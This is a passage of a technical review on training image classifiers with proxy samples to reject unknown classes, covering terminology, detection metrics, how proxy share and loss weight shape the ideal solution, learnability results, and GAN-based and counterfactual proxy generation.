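# Training classifiers with stand-in samples for unknown classes: methods, proportion and transfer

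## Unknown classes, proxy samples and how detection is measured

Open-set classification is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier only does the sorting. A network that distinguishes 116 kinds of dog has one output for each kind and no output for "none of these". It will therefore classify a photograph of a wolf as a dog, perhaps a husky or malamute, and may well do so with high probability. One remedy is to include some non-dogs in the training data and train the network to reject them, in the hope that it will also reject other non-dogs, since no training sample can cover everything that isn't a dog.

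The known classes are the ones the classifier learns to name, here the breeds; researchers also call their samples in-distribution (ID). Unknown classes are absent from all the training data and appear only when the classifier is in use. Proxy samples, or proxies, belong to no known class and stand in for the unknown classes during training. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) built a test with all three groups. From ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they took 116 dog classes as known, 67 classes of other four-legged animals as proxies and 166 classes of non-animals as unknown. The non-animals are shown to the network only during testing.

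The terminology is inconsistent. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, call the proxy classes "known unknowns" and the remaining unknown classes "unknown unknowns". Palechor and colleagues find these terms more confusing than helpful and write "negatives"; other authors write "background", "garbage" or "auxiliary outliers". The research fields also overlap. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that several fields each treated training on outliers from other datasets as a new idea. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is the broadest term. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, point out that a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar viewpoint is out of distribution even though its class is not new.

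Unknowns also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. For a dog classifier, a wolf is a near unknown and a teapot is a far one. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) suspect that near unknowns are both harder to detect and more dangerous to miss. They give the example of a diagnostic system that confidently classifies a new disease as a known one.

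### Why a softmax output can be confident about a wolf

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for husky, malamute and poodle give the husky a probability of 94%, and so do logits of 14, 11 and 10. If a wolf produces a weak husky score and even weaker scores for everything else, the probabilities don't show that all the scores were weak. Dhamija and colleagues trace this criticism to 1990 work on handwritten characters by Ofer Matan and colleagues.

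Ordinary training does not correct it, because the loss rewards a high probability for the right breed on photographs of dogs and does not constrain the outputs for anything else.

One can still try to reject an input when its highest class probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), falls below a threshold. This standard baseline needs no proxies, but it relies on the network spreading its probability over many classes when the input belongs to none. Shafaei and colleagues illustrate that popular ImageNet networks often give a high probability to some arbitrary class instead.

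### Using proxies, and finding them

The two main ways to train on proxies are a reject class and uniform-output training. A reject class, the older method, is an extra output that the network learns to choose for every proxy. Many object detectors work this way. Uniform-output training adds no output. Instead, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees a proxy. With 116 breeds, each gets a little under 1%. This training makes a low MSP a more reliable sign of an unknown.

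Dhamija and colleagues object to the reject class because it forces all unknowns, even ones as different as a wolf and a teapot, into one region of the network's internal feature space, regardless of how much each resembles a known class. Shafaei and colleagues doubt that a "None" class is workable at all. They ask whether it covers every possible image or only natural ones, how a finite sample could capture its diversity, and how much bigger the model would have to be. The concern about finite samples applies equally to uniform-output training. With a reject class, the detection score can be either the probability of the reject output or the highest probability among the known classes. Palechor and colleagues use the latter.

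The simplest way to obtain proxies is to collect them. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) exposed image classifiers to large sets of miscellaneous photographs and text classifiers to sentences from Wikipedia. Collected proxies are plentiful and real, but they usually come from a different dataset than the known samples, so they differ in other ways besides class. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors tend to overfit to these differences, which leaves their performance on real unknowns uncertain.

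Held-out negative classes avoid much of this problem. The researcher sets aside some real classes from the same collection and uses them as proxies, as with the four-legged animals above. This method requires spare labelled classes, and the proxies can be no more varied than the collection.

Researchers can also generate proxy samples. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that most open-set research uses generated proxies. Methods include producing synthetic outliers with a generative network, mixing two known samples, and sampling points in a network's feature space where known samples are rare. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) create outliers with text-guided inpainting, which fills part of an image to match a written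 description, and then train an object detector with an added class for these outliers.

### Five meanings of "amount"

Ask how much proxy data a method uses and the answer may be any of five quantities:

- The number of distinct proxies available to the network.
- Their variety. A thousand photographs of foxes and one photograph each of a thousand different things are equal in number and very unequal in what they cover.
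- Their share, written ρ, meaning the fraction of training samples that are proxies. Networks train on small batches, so in practice this is often the share of each batch. Half of every batch can come from a pool of a hundred proxies, repeated endlessly, or from a pool of ten million.
- Their loss weight, written λ, the factor by which the training procedure multiplies the loss on proxies before adding it to the loss on known samples.
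- The share of unknowns at test time. This is a property of the test and has no bearing on what the network learned.

A single experiment involves all five. For a scene classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues drew proxies from an ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes, after removing the thousand classes of the standard set. They used 512 proxies at each training step, set λ to 0.5, and tested with one unknown sample for every five known ones. Calculating the proxies' share of each training step also requires the number of known samples in that step.

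Bitterwolf and colleagues used batches with twice as many proxies as known samples, so ρ was two thirds, and kept λ at 1. They averaged the loss separately over the proxies and the known samples, so doubling the number of proxies did not double their relative weight in training, as it would have with a single average over all samples. Reproducing the balance between proxies and known samples therefore requires knowing λ and how the losses were averaged, as well as the ratio of proxies to known samples.

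### The metrics, with forty photographs

Suppose the dog classifier receives 20 test photographs of dogs and 20 of things from unknown classes. The table gives invented results, grouped by MSP. Its last two columns show the result of accepting every photograph at or above that MSP and rejecting the rest.

| MSP | Dogs, breed right | Dogs, breed wrong | Unknowns | Dogs accepted and correctly named | Unknowns accepted |
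|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 35% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 85% | 100% |

Closed-set accuracy ignores the unknowns and the threshold. The classifier names 17 of 20 dogs correctly, so it is 85%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown sample looks more unknown than a random known one. The dogs and unknowns form 400 pairs. The unknown has the lower MSP in 323 of them, and the two tie in 43, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 344.5 out of 400, or 86.1%, where guessing would give 50%. AUROC does not measure whether the classifier names the breeds correctly, which Palechor and colleagues criticize. If the classifier had misnamed all 20 dogs at the same MSPs, its AUROC would still be 86.1%.

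FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so its value depends on which group counts as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Catching 95% of the unknowns (19 of 20) then requires rejecting every photograph that scores 0.80 or below, which also rejects 10 of the 20 dogs, so FPR95 is 50%. Many other papers treat the known samples as positive. Keeping 95% of the dogs (19 of 20) then requires accepting every photograph that scores 0.40 or above, which also accepts 15 of the 20 unknowns, so FPR95 is 75% for the same network and photographs. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the positive class and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

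The convention that treats known samples as positive is older than Outlier Exposure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the metric that way, and a later survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), does so in effect by defining FPR95 as the proportion of unknowns mistaken for known samples. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) sorted a number of papers by convention and found that they cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, still mixes them. It defines unknowns as the positive class but measures FPR95 at the point where 95% of the *known* data is correctly classified. Lower is better under either convention, but figures computed under different conventions can't be compared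 directly. Neither can figures measured at different true-positive rates, such as the FPR95 that Hendrycks and colleagues report for images and the FPR90 they report for text.

Precision depends on the proportion of unknowns in the test set, whereas AUROC and FPR95 do not. If the classifier rejects every input with an MSP of 0.40 or below, it flags 13 unknowns and 2 dogs, for a precision of 87%. With five times as many dogs in the test set and the same distribution of MSPs, it flags 13 unknowns and 10 dogs, and precision falls to 57%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which many papers report alongside AUROC, therefore also depends on this proportion, as well as on which class is treated as positive.

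Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) to cover both parts of the task. For each threshold, the OSCR curve plots the fraction of known samples that the classifier both accepts and names correctly against the fraction of unknowns it accepts. These fractions are the last two columns of the table. At the lowest threshold, the classifier rejects nothing and the curve ends at the closed-set accuracy, 85%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 lowers the fraction of correctly classified knowns by ten percentage points and cuts the accepted unknowns from 100% to 15%. Neither accuracy nor AUROC would show this trade-off. Some papers report single points from the curve. Bisgin and colleagues note that others give one number for OSCR without saying how they computed it, and guess that it is the area under the curve.

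### Fresh samples and new classes

Suppose the dog classifier is trained with foxes, horses and cats as proxies, and then rejects nearly all of a fresh set of photographs of those animals. This shows that it can recognise the three proxy classes, which is ordinary supervised learning. It doesn't show that the classifier would reject a wolf, which it never saw in training. According to Dhamija and colleagues, using a reject class assumes that if the network reliably rejects the proxies, the reject output will also score higher than every known class on inputs from any unseen class. They argue that this is true by construction on many academic datasets but need not be true in the world at large.

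A flexible network can learn to separate two particular sets of images by incidental differences between them, and fresh samples from the same two sets will share those differences. Shafaei and colleagues therefore propose a test with three datasets. They train the detector to separate the known data from a second dataset, then test it on the known data against a third that was not used in training. They repeat this over all compatible combinations and average the results. Palechor and colleagues draw separate OSCR curves for unseen photographs of the proxy classes and for the unknown classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the error on test images from their proxy source but leave it out of the average.

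Test classes can be new to different degrees, though. In one experiment, Dhamija and colleagues use the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as the known classes. They split the superclasses of its sister dataset, CIFAR-100, into two halves, one for proxies and one for testing. The test classes are new but come from the same source as the proxies, so a network that had only learned to tell the two datasets apart could still score well. Dhamija and colleagues also test on photographs of house numbers, where both the classes and the source are new. Palechor and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by drawing known, proxy and unknown classes all from ImageNet, so the network can't separate them by dataset.

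Tuning can also expose a method to the unknown classes used in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that two earlier methods were tuned separately for each set of test unknowns, using samples from that set. They chose their own λ without the test unknowns, using material such as random noise and scrambled or colour-inverted copies of the known images.

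## What the share of proxies does to the training objective

The ideal solution to a training loss is the set of outputs a classifier would give if it had unlimited data and could choose the best output for each input separately. For both ways of training on proxies, we can write this solution exactly and see how it changes as proxies make up more of the data. Real networks only approximate it, but we can use it to separate the effects of the proxy share from the effects of imperfect training.

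The solution depends on the density p of known samples at an input x and the density q of proxies there. If p/q is 4 at some photograph, similar photographs are four times as common in a set of dog photographs as in an equally large set of proxies. Let P(k|x) be the probability that a known sample at x belongs to class k, and m the largest of these probabilities. A fairly clear photograph of a husky might have m = 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over similar breeds.

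### The reject class

If a fraction ρ of the training samples are proxies, then proxies and known samples occur at x in the proportion ρq to (1 − ρ)p. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. Its average is lowest when each output equals the frequency of its class at x, so the ideal reject output is

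r = ρq / (ρq + (1 − ρ)p)

and the ideal output for known class k is (1 − r)P(k|x). The effect of ρ is easiest to see in the log-odds:

log(r / (1 − r)) = log(q/p) + log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The share of proxies appears only in the last term of the log-odds, which is the same for every input. Raising the share from 50% to 80% adds log 4, about 1.39, to all the log-odds. This doesn't change how the inputs rank by r, so the AUROC and FPR95 computed from r also stay the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this for any positive ratio of proxies to known samples.

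The decisions do change if the classifier picks its largest output. For the husky photograph with p/q = 4 and m = 0.9, setting ρ = 0.5 gives r = 0.2 and a husky output of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the classifier accepts the photograph. At ρ = 0.8, r is 0.5 and the husky output is 0.45, so the classifier rejects it. In general, it rejects an input when p/q is below ρ/((1 − ρ)m). For m = 0.9, this cutoff rises from 1.1 at ρ = 0.5 to 4.4 at ρ = 0.8. A larger share therefore makes the ideal classifier reject more unknowns and more dogs without making it better at telling them apart. Setting a threshold on r afterwards, using validation data, can undo the shift.

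### Uniform-output training

In uniform-output training, the proxies act directly on the known-class probabilities f_k. If the training procedure averages the loss separately over known samples and proxies, and multiplies the proxies' part by λ, the expected loss at x is

−p Σ P(k|x) log f_k − λq Σ (1/K) log f_k

The total coefficient of −log f_k is pP(k|x) + λq/K. Since the outputs must sum to one, the loss is lowest when they are proportional to these coefficients:

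f_k = sP(k|x) + (1 − s)/K, where s = p / (p + λq)

The ideal output is thus a mixture of the ordinary class probabilities and the uniform distribution. If the procedure instead pools all the samples and takes one unweighted average, λ equals ρ/(1 − ρ), and s equals 1 − r, with r taken from the reject class. A proxy share of one third then gives λ = 0.5, and a share of 80% gives λ = 4.

The mixture multiplies every class probability by the same s and adds the same constant, so the most probable class doesn't change and the ideal closed-set accuracy doesn't depend on λ. This relies on the target being uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that one could train towards the class frequencies instead when classes differ in size, though the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets. The mixture would then add more to the probabilities of common classes, and a large λ could change the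 predicted class.

The ranking by MSP can change even with the uniform target. Suppose there are ten known classes and point A is the husky photograph from before. Point B is a less clear photograph with m = 0.6, but very few proxies resemble it, so p/q is 100.

| Share ρ | λ | A: reject output | B: reject output | A: MSP | B: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
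| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The reject output ranks A as more unknown than B at every proxy share. MSP ranks B as more unknown until λ reaches about 2.6, a proxy share of 72%, and ranks A as more unknown above that.

When λ is very small, s is close to 1 wherever known samples are common, so MSP ranks inputs there by m alone, as it would without proxies. When λ is very large, it ranks them by (p/q)(m − 1/K). Raising the share therefore makes MSP depend heavily on resemblance to the proxies as well as on the classifier's confidence in the class. The highest known-class output, (1 − r)m, which Palechor and colleagues use as the score with a reject class, changes in the same way. Under this score, the order of A and B flips at a share of about 68%.

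### Two quantities behind several methods

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that many detectors trained on proxies estimate the same two things: the probability 1 − r that an input is a known sample, and the class probabilities P(k|x). In their view, the detectors differ mainly in how they combine the two. To compare the combinations, they trained networks with the same architecture and schedule on CIFAR-10, using proxies from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. The table gives FPR95 with known samples as the positive class, so each figure is the percentage of unknowns accepted.

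| Training and score | OpenImages (proxy source) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies, MSP | 63.7 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Reject class, 1 − r | 0.05 | 2.4 | 72.0 |
| Reject class, (1 − r)m | 1.7 | 7.5 | 55.2 |
| Uniform-output training, MSP | 3.5 | 9.6 | 54.1 |

The reject output alone is almost perfect on new images from the proxy source and very good on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are near unknowns for CIFAR-10, it does worse than training without proxies. The reject output's ideal value depends only on p/q, and a photograph of an unknown animal can look much more like CIFAR-10 than like a typical OpenImages photograph. Including the classifier's confidence recovers most of the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend (1 − r)m as the safest choice when nothing is known about the unknowns.

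They also varied λ from 0.1 to 2 in uniform-output training. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the acceptance rate for images from the proxy source fell from 12.6% to 1.7%, but the rate for CIFAR-100 rose from 48.4% to 56.0%. This fits the formula, because a larger λ gives more weight to p/q, which helps identify OpenImages images but is misleading for CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average acceptance rate over six test sets fell from 52.4% at λ = 0.1 to 33.3% at λ = 2. Most of this drop came from house numbers and artificial noise, while the rate for CIFAR-10 images hardly changed. The best λ therefore depends on which unknown classes appear in use.

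Uniform-output training also has a weakness that no choice of λ removes. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins, with poker chips as proxies. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side spreads the probability evenly across the countries. The training target for a poker chip is the same even spread, so the two get the same MSP, although a reject class would separate them easily.

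### Why real networks can lose accuracy

In the ideal solution, proxies never change which known class scores highest. But in a real network, the same weights produce the outputs for proxies and for samples from known classes, so training on one changes the outputs for the other.

The gradients show how large this effect can be. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a logit is the output minus the target. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 on two photographs, one of a husky and one of a proxy fox. The gradient on the husky logit is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for the husky and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, multiplied by λ, for the fox. At λ = 1, the fox lowers that logit eight times as strongly as the husky raises it. An ideal network could lower it for foxes only, but a network that recognises huskies partly by their pointed ears will also lower it for some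 huskies, perhaps below the logit for malamute.

Limited data add to the problem. In a batch of 100 samples, raising the share of proxies from 50% to 80% cuts the number of dogs from 50 to 20, so the network needs more steps to see the same number of dogs. When the data include few dogs in an unusual pose, a handful of similar-looking proxies can also make p/q seem much lower for that pose than it is.

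Energy-based detection computes a score from the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and trains the network to give known samples a higher score than proxies. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to this objective gives the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier. But when they fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier this way, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.5%.

Such a loss isn't inevitable. In the same comparison, accuracy was 77.2% with uniform-output training and 77.6% with the reject class. Over the twentyfold range of λ, accuracy under uniform-output training varied by only about 0.3 percentage points on either dataset, with no steady trend. Sharing weights can even improve the detection of unknowns. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared training one shared network with training separate networks for the two quantities, which has the same ideal solution. On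 CIFAR-100, the shared network accepted 33.1% of unknowns on average, while the separate networks accepted 41.9%. These experiments vary the weight of the proxies, whereas Ilyas and colleagues vary the share of proxies in their street scenes.

Class weights can offset a large proxy set. Proxies usually outnumber the samples of any one known class, so with a reject class, Palechor and colleagues multiply the loss on each sample of class c by N/(C·N_c), where N is the total number of training samples, C the number of outputs and N_c the number of samples in class c. The weights in each class then sum to N/C, so every class has the same total weight.

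The test with 116 dog classes uses about 116,000 training photographs of dogs and 70,000 of other four-legged animals as proxies, so proxies make up 37% of the data. After weighting, the reject class counts as one class in 117, which reduces the effective share of proxies to 0.9% and gives each proxy about one seventieth of the weight of a dog photograph. An ideal classifier that picks its largest output then rejects a photograph only if the density of proxies at that point exceeds the density of the most likely breed.

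Palechor and colleagues train for uniform outputs with Dhamija and colleagues' entropic open-set loss and leave all the weights at 1, so the effective share of proxies remains 37%. Their comparison of the two methods therefore also compares two very different shares. The share can change how samples rank by their highest known-class probability, so some of any difference between the methods may come from the weights.

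### Inputs that resemble neither group

The expected loss at an input is weighted by p + λq, so where both densities are close to zero, the classifier can output anything with almost no effect on the loss. If the known classes are dogs and the proxies are foxes, horses and cats, a teapot lies in such a region. Raising λ or ρ doesn't help, because it multiplies a q that is practically zero. The network's output for the teapot depends on how it extrapolates from the animals, and can't be predicted from the ideal solution.

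Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend, in principle, choosing proxies that cover every possible input, so that p/q is defined everywhere. Uniform noise formally meets this condition because it could produce any image. They trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, and its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs. The network separated the two perfectly but couldn't reliably detect images from other datasets. Noise is so unlikely to produce anything like a photograph that the network never has to learn to distinguish the known photographs from others.

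This also helps explain why density estimation works poorly as a detector. Ranking inputs by p is equivalent to ranking them by the ideal output of a network trained against uniform noise, because the proxy density q is then constant. Proxies therefore have to be reasonably common in the regions where unknowns will occur, not just have nonzero density there.

### What known samples alone can guarantee

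Without proxies, q disappears and a method must infer from the known samples alone where the unknowns might be. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the best classifier available to it as the number of known samples grows. The method must do so at a guaranteed rate that holds for every permitted pairing of known and unknown distributions.

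If every pairing of known and unknown distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because the two can overlap. Suppose that a fifth of the known samples and a fifth of the unknowns fall in a region where they can't be told apart, and that a fraction α of the test samples are unknown. If α is below one half, the best classifier accepts everything in the region, for an error rate of 0.2α. If α is above one half, it rejects everything there, for an error rate of 0.2(1 − α). The lowest possible error therefore rises to 10% at α = 0.5 and then falls. Known samples carry no information about α, so a method trained only on them returns the same classifier whatever α is. That classifier's error is linear in α, so it can't equal the lowest possible error at every α.

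*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility result for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either, because unknowns may still lie arbitrarily close to the known samples. For fully connected networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but this helps little, because with a single known class the model must be able to represent almost every possible division of those inputs into accepted and rejected ones.

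The results are better for far unknowns, which are at least a fixed distance from the known samples. Their detection is learnable with suitable models, and under mild conditions a method based on distances to the nearest training samples achieves this. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is learnable for near unknowns, which may overlap with the known classes.

Some of the negative results on learning OOD detection depend on a uniform requirement, under which one guarantee must cover all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of these results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform requirement, which lets the number of samples needed differ from case to case.

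Fang and colleagues exclude training on proxies as too strong an assumption, so none of their theorems applies to it. Proxies do supply information about where unknowns may lie, but that information is only as good as the match between proxies and unknowns.

### The distance between proxies and unknowns

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived a bound that makes this dependence explicit. They measure the gap between proxies and real unknowns by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance samples must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

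The argument takes three steps. Assume that the uniform-output loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. Match each unknown with a proxy in the cheapest way, so that the loss on the unknown exceeds the loss on its partner by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs, the loss on unknowns is at most the loss on proxies plus LW. After adding the loss on known samples and allowing for finite data, the bound is, with high probability,

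loss on known samples + λ × loss on unknowns ≤ lowest achievable loss on known samples and proxies + λLW + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of known samples and of the number of proxies, but the middle term doesn't shrink with either. A million more photographs from the same source would improve the estimate of what to do with that source but would not change W.

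The bound gives an upper limit and doesn't predict the actual value. Nobody can calculate W for unknowns that haven't appeared yet, and for a deep network L may be so large that the limit is of little practical use. The proof also assumes bounded losses, which for cross-entropy requires bounded logits. The guarantee is weaker for near unknowns, where it matters most, because a network that assigns high confidence to a husky and almost uniform probabilities to a wolf must change its output over a short distance, which requires a large L.

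Published results at least point in the same direction. With OpenImages as proxies, Bitterwolf and colleagues' uniform-output network accepted 54.1% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report 29.4% for the same known and unknown classes, with proxies from 80 Million Tiny Images. That collection is so close to CIFAR that researchers have to remove CIFAR images from it before training. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the source of the proxies may not explain the whole difference.

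Since W cannot be reduced directly, Wang and colleagues try to reduce its effect. Their method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains against the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the proxies. In the bound, this distance is subtracted from W, so increasing it shrinks the gap term until that term reaches zero. But the network must also give nearly uniform outputs on a wider range of inputs. If the distance is too large, these include inputs that resemble the known classes, and the lowest achievable loss rises.

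In practice, DAL shifts each proxy's internal features in the direction that increases its loss and trains the network on the result. The theorem uses a distance between inputs, so its guarantee doesn't carry over directly to this version. Over five test sets, DAL reduced the average FPR95, under the same convention, from 43.1% to 29.7% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and from 4.7% to 2.7% with CIFAR-10. With large shifts and too large a distance, training could fail altogether. The gain on near unknowns was modest. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the percentage of CIFAR-100 images accepted fell from 29.4% to 25.5%.

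## Unknowns generated from the known classes by GANs and by mixing

DAL needs a collection of proxies to shift, but several other methods make every proxy from the known classes. A dog classifier, for example, would train on images that are almost huskies, or half poodle and half beagle, without needing photos of foxes. Because these proxies include no real unknown class, every unknown class in the test is new, and any improvement from the proxies counts as transfer.

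### Blending classes in a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposing losses. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training alternates between the two networks. One step makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones, and the next adjusts the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. If this works, the generated images end up distributed like the training images.

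A perfect GAN trained on dogs produces dogs, which cannot serve as proxies for unknown classes. A researcher therefore has to push the generator away from the known classes.

In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) create stand-ins for unknown classes by blending known ones. Their method, G-OpenMax, uses a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a vector with one entry per known class among its inputs. During training, this vector has a 1 for the desired class and 0 everywhere else. After training, they give the generator vectors with the weight spread over several classes, such as 0.6 for the digit three and 0.4 for the digit five.

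Some blends still look like a known class, so G-OpenMax filters them with an ordinary classifier. It treats the class with the largest weight in the blend as the correct label and keeps only the images that the classifier mislabels. These images train the reject class of a second classifier. G-OpenMax then adjusts the second classifier's scores with OpenMax, an older method that lowers a class's score when the network's activations are unusually far from that class's average.

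The check can put a legible digit in the reject class. For example, if a blend of three and five comes out as a legible five but the three had the larger weight, the classifier's answer of five counts as an error. Salehi and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the classifier's answer must match none of the blended classes, but the original paper uses the looser one.

Ge and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with six digits known and four unknown, and on a set of handwritten symbols with 60 known classes and 35 unknown. With the best threshold, G-OpenMax recognised nearly ten percentage points more of the unknown samples than OpenMax did. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. They saw no obvious improvement on ImageNet photographs, where the blends either had unrealistic colours and structure or looked like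 a single class.

The method assumes that unknown classes share properties with the known ones. For a system trained on characters, an unknown would be another character, not a colour photograph. Digits fit this assumption well because they are made of similar strokes. Ge and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classes have too few features in common to fit it. They don't report how many generated images they kept, so the share of proxies in their training data isn't known.

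### Training the generator and the classifier together

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) wanted proxies just outside the known classes, and they showed why with a toy example of two clusters in a plane, one for each class. They trained a network to classify the clusters and give uniform outputs on 100 proxies. When they scattered the proxies over a square 100 units wide, the network remained overconfident in the area around the clusters. When they scattered the same number over a square 40 units wide, the network was confident only on the clusters and gave nearly uniform outputs even in the outer area without proxies.

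The smaller square has 16% of the area, so 100 proxies cover it about six times as densely. Lee and colleagues expect that enough proxies from the large square would work too, but the number needed in the space of all images may be practically infinite. They hope that a good boundary around the known classes will extend outwards, as it did in the plane, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

To get such proxies for images, they added a second term to the generator's loss:

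generator loss = usual GAN loss + β × distance of the classifier's output from uniform

The usual GAN loss pulls the generated images towards the known data, while a second term moves them towards regions where the classifier is unsure, so they should end up on the edge of the known classes. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, which learns to classify the known samples and give uniform outputs on the generated ones. Each network's training therefore changes the other's.

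Each step uses equal numbers of real and generated images, 64 or 128 of each, so ρ is one half. The generator makes a new batch at every step, so the number of distinct proxies has no fixed limit, but their variety is limited by what the generator can produce.

In the classifier's loss, the factor β is the loss weight λ. It also controls how close the generated samples lie to the boundary through the generator's loss, according to *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019). Raising β therefore gives these samples more weight and also changes where they lie. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, but comparing these values couldn't isolate the effect of proportion.

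The table gives results with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Each figure is the percentage of unknowns that the network rejects when it accepts 95% of the known samples. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

| Training | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies | 13.7 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| House numbers as proxies, uniform output | 99.8 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
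| House numbers as proxies, reject class | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Joint GAN | 25.4 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Joint GAN with diversity term | 13.2 | 44.8 | 49.1 |

With house numbers as proxies, the network learned to reject house numbers but became worse at rejecting everything else. The reject class did worst, which fits its reliance on unknowns resembling the proxies, since photographs of scenes don't resemble house numbers. The generated proxies improved the rejection of house numbers much less, but they improved rejection on all three test sets.

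Real proxies aren't always worse, however. With house numbers as the *known* classes, a network trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as proxies rejected practically every image from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, while the joint GAN reached about 99% on both. CIFAR-10 is far more varied than a set of house numbers, so it better represents the unknown images a classifier might receive.

The last row of the table comes from a version that penalises the generator when the images in a batch resemble one another. The added variety helped on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN but hurt on house numbers. Lee and colleagues thought the gains too small and uncertain to justify the extra complexity, and left the penalty optional. Still, the generator's limited coverage seems to be a weakness. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that, even after much tuning, a jointly trained GAN produced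 samples near the known data but did not cover the whole boundary.

With the joint GAN, closed-set accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on house numbers. The detection results are probably somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose β, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from each set of test unknowns.

### Moving a real image until no class fits

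A third approach starts from real images. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) asked what an image of a known class would look like if it were changed just enough to belong to no known class.

Their GAN has an additional network, the encoder, which turns an image into a latent vector from which the generator can approximately reconstruct it. To make a proxy, they pick a training image x at random and encode it. They then change the latent vector z by gradient descent, for a fixed number of steps, to reduce

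squared distance between z and the encoding of x + log(1 + Σ exp(logit_k))

where the logits are an ordinary classifier's scores for the image that the generator makes from z. The generator turns the final z into an image, which goes into the reject class.

The second term is the negative log-probability of a hypothetical extra class with a logit of zero. Suppose there are six known classes, and the classifier gives the original image a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the others. The term is then about 8. If the search lowers all six logits to −3, the term falls to about 0.26. Because the extra class's logit is fixed at zero, the term is small only when all the known classes have low logits. An even split between two classes with high logits would lower the MSP but leave this term large.

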